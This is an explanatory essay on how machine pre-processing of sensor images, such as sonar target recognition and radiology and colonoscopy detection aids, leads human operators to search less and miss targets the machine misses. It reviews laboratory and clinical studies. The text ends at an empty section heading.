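# Cognitive offloading in human-machine teams: how delegating perception to machines can make operators passive

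## What it means to delegate perception to a machine

Cognitive offloading is the use of something outside one's head to reduce the mental work of a task, as a shopping list does for memory and a calculator does for arithmetic. Machines now also do some of the work of perception. Software analyzes radar, sonar, video, X-ray and medical images first, then gives a person marks, labels or a sorted queue, either with the images or in place of them. That person, whom researchers call the operator, may be a radiologist, pilot, driver, factory inspector or sonar analyst, and is still responsible for the result. The worry is that when a machine has already done part of the looking, operators stop looking for themselves and become passive.

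When an analyst searches for mines on the seabed, an uncrewed underwater vehicle goes out first, carrying a side-scan sonar that sends sound out to either side and records the echoes. Software turns the echoes into an image tied to map coordinates. A mine appears as a bright spot with a shadow behind it, and a rock often looks the same. An automatic target recognition (ATR) program scans the image and draws a rectangle around whatever looks like a mine. Some systems then discard part of those detections. Steiniger, Schroder and Stoppe used a neural network for this in *Reducing the false alarm rate of a simple sidescan sonar change detection system* and cut false alarms by up to 57.5% compared with a cruder filter based on pixel brightness. The commercial package described in Unmanned Systems Technology's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) System* also scores each object for how "mine-like"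 it is and merges repeated detections of the same object. The analyst opens the file only after these steps and decides which objects a diver or another vehicle should look at more closely.

This equipment is now common. SeeByte, which makes the package, lists the US, UK, Dutch, Belgian, Australian and New Zealand navies as customers on its *ATR System* page. *Undersea drones* (Mishra, 2026) reports that India's new portable vehicles use deep learning to identify mine-like objects on their own.

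By the time the analyst sits down, the software has already made many decisions, and the analyst can reverse only some of them. A box around a rock is easy to overrule because the analyst can see the rock on the screen. A mine without a box is also on the screen, but the analyst has to search the unmarked seabed to find it. The analyst cannot review a detection that the second program discarded, because no trace of it remains.

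### How perception differs from memory and arithmetic

*Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) gives the standard definition of the term, which is using physical action, with the body or an object, to reduce the thinking a task requires. Examples include tilting one's head to view a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder. Sonar software fits this definition only loosely, because the analyst may take no action. Someone higher up bought the software, and it runs before the shift starts.

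Delegating perception differs from delegating memory or arithmetic in that the person may never have had the original material. A person who writes a list once had its contents in mind, and a person who doubts a calculator still has the numbers and can redo the sum. But if software drops a faint echo, the analyst has no memory of it to compare with the result and no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

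The contrast is easy to overstate, because people are also poor at noticing changes in their memory aids. In the experiments of *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation*, researchers secretly altered the external stores in which people had saved information. The participants rarely noticed, and often came to "remember" items that the researchers had inserted. Having once known something makes it possible to catch a change but doesn't guarantee it, and a filter on sensor data can remove even that possibility.

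### Four stages and five kinds of pre-processing

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) proposed a scheme for describing what a machine takes over, and researchers in the field still use it. It has four stages, which roughly follow the steps by which a person handles information:

1. Information acquisition: gathering and selecting data.
2. Information analysis: combining and interpreting the data.
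3. Decision and action selection: choosing or recommending what to do.
4. Action implementation: doing it.

In a hospital, an alarm that alerts a nurse to an abnormal reading automates acquisition. A program that combines symptoms into a diagnosis automates analysis, one that recommends a drug automates decision-making, and the pump that delivers the drug automates implementation.

Pre-processing is whatever the machine does to sensor data before the operator sees it, and most of it is acquisition or analysis. Filtering, which removes data the machine classes as noise or clutter, is acquisition. So is cueing, which marks a possible target with a box, circle or arrow and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. Labelling is analysis, because a name or a "mine-like" score is an interpretation. Merging sensors is also analysis. When software fuses a radar track and a camera track into one symbol,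 the operator gets a cleaner display but may lose useful evidence that the two sensors disagreed.

Sorting a queue is harder to classify. If the operator works through every case, putting the suspicious ones on top just organises the data, but if the operator runs out of time halfway, the sorting has in effect decided which cases nobody will read. *Human in the loop for autonomous underwater threat recognition* describes a deliberate decision of this kind in mine hunting. Researchers used sonar images from real exercises off the Belgian coast to map how difficult it was to recognise objects on each stretch of seafloor, then used the map to divide the images between human experts and algorithms.

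The scheme also separates the stages a little more neatly than real machines do. ATR software has to classify an object before it can draw a box around it, so a box that seems only to point at the object also gives the analyst a conclusion, without showing the evidence behind it. Stage and authority together make up a system's degree of automation, which affects how well operators take over when the machine fails.

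### Hits, misses and false alarms

When a target is present, a detector, whether human or machine, either finds it (a hit) or misses it. When there is no target, the detector either reports nothing (a correct rejection) or raises a false alarm. The hit rate is the share of real targets it finds.

Signal detection theory separates two properties of a detector that these counts mix together, its sensitivity and its criterion. Suppose every image gives the detector some amount of evidence for a mine. The amounts form one bell curve for images with mines and another for images without. Images with mines give more evidence on average, but the curves overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the detector tells mines from everything else, measured as the distance between the peaks of the curves in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is the amount of evidence at which the detector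 switches from "no mine" to "mine". They are calculated as d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) and c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A detector with a negative c is called liberal, meaning that it needs little evidence to report a mine.

For *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) built a simulated mine-hunting aid with two settings. They showed 70 university students sonar images, half of them with artificial mines inserted, and the aid drew rectangles around suspected mines. The first four rows of the table give the counts for the aid, and the other rows are calculated from them.

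| | Cautious setting | Liberal setting |
|---|---|---|
| Hits, out of 50 images with a mine | 39 | 45 |
| Misses | 11 | 5 |
| False alarms, out of 50 images without | 6 | 12 |
| Correct rejections | 44 | 38 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | about 2.0 | about 2.0 |
| Criterion (c) | +0.20 | −0.29 |
| Boxes that hold a mine, if half the images have one | 87% | 79% |
| Boxes that hold a mine, if 1 image in 100 has one | 6% | 4% |

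Both settings classify 83 of 100 images correctly, and neither is better at telling mines from rocks. The liberal setting has six fewer misses and six more false alarms. Navies tend to prefer it because a missed mine can sink a ship, while a false alarm wastes a few minutes. Knocton and colleagues note that real ATR systems typically use liberal settings for this reason, although the exact settings are not public.

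The bottom two rows show how prevalence, the share of cases that contain a target, affects the results of the same detector. With 10,000 images and 100 mines, the liberal setting boxes 90 of the mines and 2,376 patches of seabed without mines, so the analyst opens about 27 boxes for each mine found. Half of the laboratory images held a mine, but mines are much rarer on real seabeds. Laboratory results on how far people trust such boxes should be read with that difference in mind.

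### What counts as passive

In research on operators, "passive" is more useful as a name for four changes in behaviour than as a remark about character. An operator who shows any one of them counts as passive.

An operator who delegates perception to a machine may become passive in four ways. The operator may look at less of an image, which an eye tracker measures directly by recording how much of the image the gaze covered or whether it came near a target the operator missed. The operator may also check the raw data less often. To measure this, experimenters hide the data behind a click or key press, count how often people open it, and compare that count with a standard for how often they should. The operator may process information less deeply, even when looking in the right place. This is the hardest of the four to measure, and researchers do it indirectly, by asking surprise questions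 about what was on the screen or by finding cases in which the operator looked at a target but failed to report it. Finally, the operator may react later, which researchers measure as the time from an event, such as a machine failure, to the operator's first response.

These need not occur together. An analyst who examines only boxes may be very quick. Nor is any of them a mistake in itself, because skipping the check saves time and does no harm unless the machine is wrong. Designers have long known about this problem. The US Federal Aviation Administration warns in *Automation* (2003), a chapter of its design standard, that people cannot stay aware of a system passively, and that less involvement brings poorer understanding and slower responses.

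### Why anyone delegates looking

The most obvious reason to delegate perception to a machine is that there can be too much for people to inspect. A sonar vehicle records far more seabed than a small team can comfortably examine, and *A Brain–Computer Interface (BCI) for the Detection of Mine-Like Objects*, by Barngrover, Althoff, DeGuzman and colleagues, describes a process that takes up large amounts of experts' time. Another reason is fatigue. Barngrover told UC San Diego that "computer vision doesn't get tired or stressed", but added that human perception still did things that computer vision could not come close to. The team therefore combined the two. *On human perception and automatic target recognition strategies* looks for the best balance between them, reporting how recognition in a real mine search at sea varied with the amount of human effort under several divisions of labour.

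People also miss targets and raise false alarms when they work without an aid. The students in the experiment by Knocton and colleagues got 70% of images right in their first block without the aid and 84% in the second, after some practice. Even with a mine in half the images, they were wrong about one time in six in that second block.

Adding a machine doesn't necessarily fix this. With the aid, the same students scored 81% at the cautious setting and 82% at the liberal one, no better than their own practised performance or the aid's 83%. At the liberal setting, their sensitivity (d′) was significantly lower than in the second block without help. The students were novices and the aid was no better than they were, so these results don't undermine the case for automatic target recognition (ATR) in general. But they do show that a person and a machine working together don't automatically outperform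 either one alone.

### When people may choose how much to hand over

Operators seldom choose whether a machine does part of their visual work. To find out what people do when they can choose, the psychologist Basil Wahn and co-authors have run a series of experiments on multiple object tracking, a standard test of attention. Nineteen circles appear on a screen and six light up as targets. Then all the circles turn the same grey and move around for 11 seconds, after which the participant has to click on the targets. Most people can track about four at best.

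In *Offloading under cognitive load*, Wahn, Schmitz, Gerster and colleagues (2023) let participants choose at the start of each trial how many of six targets to track. Participants earned a point for each correct click and lost a point for each wrong one. They worked first alone and then with an algorithm that never made an error. The algorithm tracked every target they had not picked, and its points counted towards a shared score.

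In the first experiment, 26 people took on an average of 3.42 targets when working alone and 2.68 with the algorithm. In the second, the researchers told a new group of 26 that the algorithm was flawless, and the average fell from 3.35 alone to 2.19 with the algorithm. The larger drop looks like an effect of that information, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and the data hardly favour either an effect or no effect.

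Offloading raised people's accuracy on the targets they kept from 94% to 97% in the first experiment and from 93% to 97% in the second. Tiredness probably doesn't explain why they took on fewer targets. The solo trials always came first, but 32 people in an earlier study did 100 trials alone and took on no fewer targets as the trials went on.

In the first experiment, nobody told the participants how good the algorithm was, so they had good reason to check it. About a fifth reported trying to, but they stopped after a few trials, once they had seen it succeed. No one reported monitoring it throughout.

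Participants still kept two or three targets for themselves, although handing all six to a perfect tracker would have given the maximum score every time. Lack of information about the score doesn't seem to be the reason. In *The Role of Feedback in Cognitive Offloading during Human-Computer Collaboration*, Trierweiler, Wiese and Wahn (2025) showed participants the team's result after each trial, and these participants offloaded no more than an earlier group without feedback. However, teams in both groups were already scoring about 5.8 out of 6, so participants had little to learn from the feedback.

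Boredom is a better explanation. Wahn and Schmitz (2024), in *A bonus task boosts people's willingness to offload cognition to an algorithm*, let 78 students work on pencil-and-paper puzzles about rotated shapes during any trial in which they gave the algorithm all six targets to track. In the first two of the three experiments, each solved puzzle paid 10 cents, but participants lost 5 euros of their basic 15-euro payment if overall tracking accuracy fell below 90%, so relying on the algorithm put their pay at risk.

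Participants who knew nothing about the algorithm's accuracy handed over the whole task in 51% of trials, compared with 82% among those who knew it was perfect. A third group also knew it was perfect but was not paid for the puzzles, and still handed over everything in 57% of trials. When asked why, 11 of the 26 people in that group mentioned avoiding boredom and 10 mentioned trust in the computer. Across this study and the 2023 one, the presence of another task accounted for 28% of the variation in how much people offloaded, and knowledge of the algorithm's accuracy for 8%. The 28% figure is probably the most useful in the series for anyone who runs a control room, since operators nearly always have something else to do.

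People also treat an algorithm differently from a colleague. In *Play fair*, Wahn and Wiese (2025) repeated the tracking task with a partner who was supposedly a person in the next room but was really the same kind of program. Of the 24 participants in the analysis, 18 said they had aimed for a fair split. Participants gave the supposed person targets that were closer together, and so easier to follow, than the targets given to a computer. They also handed over less than with a computer, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.074).

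Difficulty also affects how often people delegate. In *Attentional offloading during a multi-dimensional discrimination task* (Donet, Opdenaker and colleagues, 2026), people made quick visual comparisons in which either the tilt or the contrast of a pattern might change. Before each trial, one group could request a free cue telling them which of the two to attend to. They requested it on 50% of the hardest trials and 34% of the easiest. They may have skipped the cue on most easy trials because requesting it took a little effort.

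All of these findings come from low-stakes laboratory tasks, and Wahn and colleagues say their results do not carry over to settings such as medical decisions. The algorithm in the tracking task was also easier to check than a filter, because every circle stayed on the screen and a suspicious participant could have followed one of the algorithm's targets at any time. Hardly anyone did so for long. The algorithm was right on every trial in every tracking experiment, so participants who stopped checking it faced no consequences.

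## How machine marks narrow visual search

When a machine marks an image with a box or circle, the whole image stays visible, unlike with a filter, but operators often search it less carefully. This has a lot to do with how people search without a machine's help.

People don't search an image row by row, and they keep poor track of where they have looked. *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* describes experiments in which people returned to the same items several times before finding a simple target, and others in which people could not reliably mark where their eyes had rested in a scene they had just examined for three seconds. A searcher who has found nothing therefore never reaches a point where the search is plainly complete, and has to decide when to stop and answer "nothing there". Researchers call it early quitting when the searcher stops before examining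 enough of the image.

A mark first draws the operator's eye to one spot, and may then keep it there while the operator decides whether the machine is right. Afterward, it may change how long the operator searches the rest of the scene. This last effect matters most for safety because it determines whether the operator finds a target that the machine missed.

### Good cues and early quitting

Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, tested these steps on 163 people, nearly all of them online. Each image held twelve faint grey letters, turned at random angles, behind noise that imitated the texture of breast tissue in a mammogram. A third of the images contained one T among eleven Ls, and the rest contained only Ls. Participants had up to 20 seconds per image to press one key if they saw a T and another if they didn't. After some practice,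 they completed 300 images without feedback on their answers.

One group saw no marks. Two other groups shared a set of images, with a red circle on every image that contained a T. The circle surrounded the T 75% of the time for the group with good cues and 25% of the time for the group with poor cues, and otherwise surrounded an L. Half of the images without a T also had a circle around an L. Both cued groups were told that the circle would sometimes mark the target and sometimes not, so people had to work out for themselves how far to trust it.

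| | No cues | Good cues (75%) | Poor cues (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.12 | 2.87 | 2.53 |
| Hit rate, all images with a T | 63% | 78% | 67% |
| Hit rate when the circle was on the T | – | 89% | 84% |
| Hit rate when the circle was on an L | – | 42% | 62% |
| Time to answer "no T", circle on screen | – | 3.3 s | 4.5 s |
| Time to answer "no T", no circle on screen | 4.4 s | 3.5 s | 4.4 s |

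Good cues raised both sensitivity and the hit rate well above the level of the group without cues, and did not increase false alarms. But when the circle was in the wrong place, people with good cues found 42% of the Ts, a third fewer than people without circles. People with poor cues found almost as many as people without circles.

In 100 images that each contain a T, people find 63 of the Ts without circles. Good cues circle 75 of the 100, and people find about 67 of those, compared with 47 unaided. Of the 25 that the cues miss, people find 10 or 11 instead of about 16. The circles therefore help people find about 20 more targets but cause them to miss about 5 they would otherwise have found. Someone who looked only at the total would correctly see an improvement but would not see those 5 misses.

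The response times show that good cues did harm by shortening how long people were willing to keep searching after they had checked the marked letter. With good cues, people gave up on images without a T more than a second sooner. Even poor cues drew people to the marked letter early. When the circle was on the T, people answered in 1.5 seconds with good cues and 2.4 with poor ones, against 3.3 with none. Moher and colleagues expected a wrong circle to slow down people who found a T elsewhere, but those people took 3.4 to 3.6 seconds, statistically no different from people without circles. They seem to have dismissed the wrong letter quickly.

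Some of that haste had nothing to do with a circle on the screen. The group with good cues also quit early on images without one, as if working with a good aid had lowered their general idea of how much searching an image deserves. A circle then took off another quarter of a second. (In the cued groups an image without a circle never contained a T, so an alert participant could have answered at once. Few seem to have noticed. On average the good-cue group thought that 18% of such images held a T, and the poor-cue group 27%.)

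### Why poor cues did no harm

A circle around the wrong letter still affects how likely the image is to contain a T, and the effect depends on how accurate the cues are. Among 300 images, 100 contain a T. With good cues, the wrong letter is circled in 25 images that have a T elsewhere and in 100 images that have none. If someone checks the circled letter and finds an L, the chance that the image contains a T is therefore 25 in 125, or 20%. With poor cues, the wrong letter is circled in 75 images with a T and 100 without, so the chance is 75 in 175, or 43%.

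Before anyone looks at anything, the chance is 33%. So a wrong circle from a good aid makes a target less likely than it was at the start, and a wrong circle from a poor aid makes one more likely. When Moher and colleagues asked, participants put the two chances at 23% and 37%, which is not far off. (The paper scores these guesses against 12.5% and 37.5%, but those are shares of all images with a circle, including the ones where the circle was right.)

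People stopped searching early when they had some reason to expect to find little, and searched longer when they had reason to expect more. Stopping early therefore looks like a strategy, and a reasonable one for somebody who wants to get through 300 images. But there was still a 20% chance of finding something, and searching longer would only have taken these people more time. A radiologist who had just dismissed a false mark, and who knew that one such image in five held a tumour somewhere else, would presumably keep looking.

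Another possible explanation is that anything bright and distracting shortens a search. In an earlier experiment, Moher found that a conspicuous object unrelated to the target also made people stop sooner and miss more. But if distraction alone explained the effect, the poor circles should have done harm too, since they were just as red. Moher and colleagues conclude that the effect of useful cues is at least partly strategic, though they allow that the earlier distractor may have been more eye-catching than a thin circle.

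Their experiment grew out of one by Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe, *When and why might a computer-aided detection (CAD) system interfere with visual search?* (2012). Computer-aided detection is the medical name for software that marks suspicious spots. As Moher and colleagues describe it, a red circle sometimes marked a target and sometimes something else, and people missed more targets when the circle was in the wrong place. Eye tracking also showed that they looked at less of the image when marks were present. But they did not answer any faster, and some images had several marks, so it is hard to say that they quit early. The 2024 experiment found a shorter search but did not track eye movements. The two results fit together well, but neither experiment shows both a smaller searched area and a shorter search in the same people.

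Other teams have found the same problem in other set-ups. In a mammogram study by Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), people more often misjudged a mass when it lay outside the machine's prompt. The problem also seems to persist when targets are rare. Moher and colleagues cite an experiment by Russell and Kunar in which cues had similar effects when only 2% of images contained a target.

### Attentional tunnelling

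A correct cue can also do harm when the operator follows it to the right object and overlooks something more important nearby. Researchers call this attentional tunnelling, and much of the early work on it came from studies of helmet displays for the US Army.

Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998), in *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, seated eight Army personnel and eight civilians in a room whose walls showed hilly terrain. Participants wore glasses that simulated a helmet-mounted display. They searched for camouflaged tanks, soldiers and land mines, one per trial, while monitoring a gauge in the display. An arrow pointed towards every tank and half of the mines, but never towards soldiers. It was always accurate, and it turned into a lock-on marker once the target came into view.

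On a tenth of the trials, a nuclear device also appeared within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier. The researchers told participants that reporting the device took priority over everything else, and gave it more contrast than the ordinary targets to make it easier to see. Participants reported 72% of the devices near an uncued soldier and 53% of those near a cued tank.

The arrows helped people find cued mines much faster than uncued ones, and just as accurately. But the designers had built the machine to point at tanks, and people failed to report nearly half of the nuclear devices beside the tanks.

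It is unclear how much of this is tunnelling in the strict sense. Each trial ended when the participant reported one object. The arrow led people to a tank quickly, while a soldier took longer to find, so people looking for a soldier had more time to notice the device. The 19-point gap may come partly from attention fixed on the tank and partly from shorter searches, in which case tunnelling and early quitting overlap.

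In *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention*, Yeh and Wickens (2000) then varied how reliable the cues were. Sixteen military personnel searched for camouflaged targets with cues that were right either always or 75% of the time. The cues again helped with expected targets and drew attention away from unexpected ones. But participants noticed more of the unexpected targets beside cued objects when the cues were 75% reliable, apparently because they had learned that the machine could be wrong and gave the cues less of their attention.

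The good cues in Moher's experiment were 75% reliable, but so were the unreliable ones here, so 75% is not a meaningful threshold. Both experiments suggest that people search the rest of the scene less when the cue is more reliable. If that holds generally, a better detector will miss fewer targets, but the operator will be less likely to catch each one it still misses.

Newer work has found weaker tunnelling. *Enhancing visual search performance*, a dissertation, reports three experiments in which participants looked for a routine target, with or without a cue, and a rarer high-priority target that was never cued. They searched on a wide desktop display, in an augmented-reality headset and in a moving virtual scene. Cues made the search more efficient in all three settings, and the tendency to miss the high-priority target appeared only as a trend.

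### What radiologists look at when software marks the image

Volunteers looking for letters may search differently from people who search images for a living, and eye tracking makes it possible to check. According to the Radiological Society of North America, one large mammography study used a small tracker placed in front of the screen. Its two infrared lights reflect off the reader's eyes, and a camera uses the reflections to compute where on the screen the reader is looking.

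In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) had 12 breast-screening radiologists from 10 institutions read 150 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, with and without commercial software that scores suspicious regions from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a patch of breast as covered if the reader's gaze rested within 2.5 degrees of it. With the software, coverage fell by about a seventh, from 11.1% of the breast to 9.5%, and time spent looking at the lesion rose from 4.4 to 5.4 seconds.

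Reading time barely changed (29.4 seconds alone and 30.8 with the software), so these radiologists did not quit early, but they spent the time differently. Their accuracy, measured as the area under the ROC curve, rose from 0.93 to 0.97. This area is the chance that a reader rates a random case with cancer as more suspicious than a random case without. Their hit rate rose from 81.7% to 87.2%, but the increase fell just short of statistical significance. Oddly, they did not look at the lesion any sooner with the software.

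Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, and the numbers give them limited support. Even without help, the radiologists looked directly at only a ninth of the breast and were still very accurate. Experts evidently see a good deal with their peripheral vision, so they may have examined areas they did not look at directly. But the numbers are averages over all the cancers, regardless of the software's score. A cancer that the software scored low would lie in the part of the breast that was now getting less attention, and a few extra misses there would barely change a total made up mostly of cancers the software had caught. The researchers raised the possibility of automation bias, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*.

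Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite with chest X-rays. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, three radiologists read 180 X-rays, 120 of which showed a single nodule or mass. The researchers set the boxes to be right 80% of the time, both on images with a lesion and on images without, and told the readers that an AI with that accuracy had drawn them. They describe the resulting pattern as "find fast, verify thoroughly". With boxes, readers reached the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner and looked at it for 1.3 seconds longer. They also spent 4.9 seconds more on each image and covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs.

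This evidence is weaker than it looks. All three readers saw the images with boxes first and without boxes at least two weeks later, so anything that makes people quicker the second time, such as familiarity with the software or loss of patience, would look like an effect of the boxes. The researchers also analysed gaze only on images where the box was on the lesion, so the extra 10.5 points don't show how people search when the machine has missed something.

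Detection results are available for the 12 X-rays that had a lesion but no box. One radiologist found 8 of these lesions in the session without boxes but only 2 in the session with them. The other two did slightly better in the session with boxes (8 against 7, and 7 against 5). The first radiologist's overall hit rate still rose with boxes, because this reader found 95 of the 96 marked lesions, up from 79. This reader's median lung coverage on the marked images also rose, from 47% to 53%, so someone with only the gaze data would have concluded that the reader was more thorough with boxes.

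One of the three trained radiologists showed the same pattern as in the letter experiment, with a large gain on what the machine marked and a loss on what it didn't. This is weak evidence because it comes from one reader and twelve images.

Marks can lengthen reading in CT colonography as well as in chest X-rays. Radiologists use these CT scans of the bowel to search for polyps, small growths that can turn into cancer. HospiMedica's *CAD Markers During Concurrent Reading of CT Colonography Images Studied* (2015) describes an experiment in which 17 experienced and 25 inexperienced readers watched videos of such scans, each with a polyp and some with a mark. The marks drew readers to the polyps sooner but made them take longer to read the scans, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015).

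### Gaze in colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, a doctor slowly withdraws a camera through the bowel and watches the video for polyps. Software can now put a box around a suspected polyp as it appears. In *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time*, Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022) showed 29 short videos to 10 novices and 11 experienced staff, once with boxes and once without, and had them press a button when they saw a polyp. Seventeen videos contained a polyp, and the other twelve contained only false alarms by the software.

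The software boxed a polyp after a median of 1.2 seconds, while people took about 2.9 seconds with the boxes and 3.0 without. They found a median of 16 of the 17 polyps either way, but with boxes they mistook normal tissue for a polyp more often (a median of six times instead of four). With boxes, the median distance their gaze travelled also fell, from 249 to 233 centimetres over all the videos and from 369 to 330 on the videos without a polyp. The second drop is more worrying, because viewers ought to be searching when there is no polyp on the screen. Troya and colleagues suspect that people were waiting for a box to appear.

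Less eye movement can also mean a calmer search, though. Ishibashi, Okusa and colleagues (2025), in *Eye movement patterns associated with colorectal adenoma detection*, tracked the eyes of five expert doctors during 158 colonoscopies. In examinations where the doctors found an adenoma, the kind of polyp most worth removing, their eyes made shorter movements than in those where they found none. They also looked more at the bottom edge of the screen, about 14% of the time compared with just under 10%. The distance the eyes travel is a doubtful measure of effort, and where they look may matter more.

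A randomised trial supports this. Doctors used an eye tracker and guidance that steered their gaze towards the edges of the screen. They found adenomas in 53.3% of patients, against 39.2% without guidance, in about the same observation time, according to the American Gastroenterological Association's report *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate*. The doctors knew which patients were in which group, and detection of advanced adenomas was similar in both, but the trial is good evidence that where doctors look affects what they find. A box that draws the eye away from the edge of the screen could therefore do harm even if the doctor's eyes move as much as before.

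Watching a video also differs from steering the camera. Radboud University Medical Center's *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assisted Polyp Detection*, a completed study, came closer to clinical practice by using eye-tracking glasses during live colonoscopies on 52 patients.

In a small result from Troya and colleagues, four of the five polyps that the software took longest to box were also among the five that unaided people took longest to find. In the letter experiment, the circles were wrong at random, so the Ts they missed were no harder to see than the others. Real software tends to fail on the images that people also find hard. An operator who searches less because the machine is good will then put the least searching into the hardest targets, and the true effect could be larger than the one Moher and colleagues measured.

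### Telling efficiency from loss

Radiologists who look at less of the breast but find more cancer may not be worse off. If software is good at finding suspicious regions, it makes sense to spend more time on them. The counterargument is that a second reader is most valuable where the machine has failed, so a radiologist who looks mainly at the regions it marks contributes less than a full second reading.

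The disagreement comes down to one number, the hit rate on targets that the machine did not mark, compared with the hit rate on the same targets when there are no marks at all. Let p be the share of targets that the machine marks, H₀ the hit rate without marks, Hₘ the hit rate on marked targets and Hᵤ the hit rate on unmarked ones. If marked and unmarked targets are equally hard to see, then

change in overall hit rate = p(Hₘ − H₀) − (1 − p)(H₀ − Hᵤ).

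For the good cues in the letter experiment, the change in overall accuracy is 0.75 × 26 − 0.25 × 21, or about 14 points. The first term is the gain from the marks, and the second is the loss from narrowed search. If operators were merely being efficient, the second term would be zero. Overall accuracy reflects only the difference between the terms, so it can rise substantially even when operators do much worse on the targets the machine misses. Real software tends to miss hard cases, so each term needs its own baseline.

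Eye tracking can show why someone missed a target. Ahmad, Mazomenos and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying key mechanisms leading to visual recognition errors for missed colorectal polyps*, showed images with 25 polyps to trainees and medical students. They separated the polyps that a person never looked at from those the person looked at but didn't recognise. The participants had no help from a machine, but the same sorting would work for people who do. If marks mainly add misses of the first kind, they have narrowed the search, and getting people to look around more should help. That won't help much if people already look at the unmarked target and still pass over it. Taib, Partridge and colleagues, in *Automation bias in action*, combined eye tracking with wrong AI suggestions in a study of 10 British screening readers.

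Good software misses few cancers, which makes it hard to study how well people find the ones it misses. If it marked 90% of the cancers in a set of 75, only seven or eight would be left unmarked. Researchers can add errors, as Matsumoto and colleagues did, but people notice how often a machine is wrong. The poor cues in the letter experiment and the 75% cues in the Army work both led people to search more widely. In a test with enough machine errors to measure the loss, participants may therefore learn to distrust the machine, which would make the loss look smaller than it is in daily use.

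## How people treat what the machine leaves unmarked or mislabels

A detector leaves most images unmarked. The operator is still responsible for these images, but has no box to examine and no obvious place to begin. Automation bias, which is following a machine's output instead of searching for evidence oneself, leads to two kinds of error. In an omission, the operator misses a target because the machine missed it. In a commission, the operator accepts the machine's mistake, such as a box around a rock or a "suspicious" label on a harmless lump. Experience seems to protect people better from commissions than from omissions, and simple arithmetic explains part of the difference.

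### Why no mark looks like an all-clear

Suppose a machine scans 10,000 images, 100 of which contain a target. It marks 90% of the images with a target and mistakenly marks 10% of those without one.

| | Images | With a target | Chance of a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 10,000 | 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Marked | 1,080 | 90 | 1 in 12 |
| Unmarked | 8,920 | 10 | 1 in 892 |

At half a minute per image, the analyst comes across a target on average every six minutes in the marked images and nearly every seven and a half hours in the unmarked ones. Someone who assumed, without opening them, that the unmarked images contained no targets would still be right about 99.9% of them.

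In signal detection theory, if a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm, and there are n images without a target for each image with one, the criterion that minimizes the total harm from errors is c = ln(n/k) / d′. Suppose an analyst has a d′ of 2 and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. Working alone on all 10,000 images (n = 99), the analyst should set c at about 0 and will find 84% of the targets. With the machine's marks, the analyst should raise c to 1.1 on the unmarked images (n = 891), which lowers the hit rate to 46%, and reduce it to −1.1 on the marked images (n = 11), which raises the hit rate to 98%. In total, the analyst now finds 93 targets instead of 84, although the hit rate on the targets the machine missed has almost halved.

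An operator can therefore miss more unmarked targets without being lazy or careless. But the calculation assumes that the machine's misses are no harder to see than other targets, and that the operator knows how good the machine is. The second assumption can fail unnoticed. If the machine's hit rate fell from 90% to 60%, it would mark 1,050 images instead of 1,080 and leave 40 targets unmarked instead of 10. The operator would see only 30 fewer marks in 10,000 images, with 94% of the marks false instead of 92%. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes an editorial in which the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good system might overlook a change in its performance after an update to the software or the mammography machine.

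### Rare targets and explicit all-clears

People miss rare targets more often than common ones even without a machine. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, review the evidence for this low-prevalence effect in laboratory searches and in breast screening. One explanation they describe, from Wolfe and Van Wert, is that when targets are rare, people stop searching sooner (the early quitting described above) and want more evidence before they answer "target".

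*Reader bias in breast cancer screening* suggests how large the problem is in practice. In this Swedish study, radiologists read a set of mammograms with a far higher proportion of cancers than a screening clinic would see. Even without AI, they had a markedly higher hit rate than the original screening assessments, but they also raised more false alarms. The rarity of cancer in screening is probably not the only reason for the difference, since a false alarm in a reader study doesn't frighten a patient or use up a clinic appointment.

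Sorting changes how rare the targets are in each pile. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that about 0.4% of women in a North American screening programme have the disease. If software removed half the cases as normal, the share among the rest would only double to 0.8%. He wondered whether radiologists would behave as if it had risen much further. In the pile that the software has cleared, prevalence falls, and the change is much larger. In the example above, it drops from 1% to 0.11%, and given the low-prevalence effect, more misses would be expected there.

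Patterson and Kunar also tested whether it matters how the machine gives an all-clear. They had 152 students each search 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer the researchers had added. Simulated software put a message beside the image instead of a mark on it. Some students saw a message only when the software flagged a possible cancer. Others saw one with every image, including "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely" for the images it had cleared.

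In every version, the software flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 normal images. An unflagged image therefore had the same chance of containing a cancer, 10 in 190 or about 5%, whether it had no message or the words "Cancer Absent". But people missed more cancers when every image had a message, and the difference in miss rates between flagged and unflagged cancers was larger. They missed the fewest when the software displayed "Cancer Present" on suspicious images and nothing on the others.

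This suggests that stating the all-clear makes people rely on it more. The experiments had no group without messages, so they can't show how many of the unflagged cancers the students would have found by themselves. Oddly, students who saw "Cancer Likely" on some images missed more of the flagged cancers than of the unflagged ones, and Patterson and Kunar have no good explanation for this.

### Relying on silence and complying with alarms

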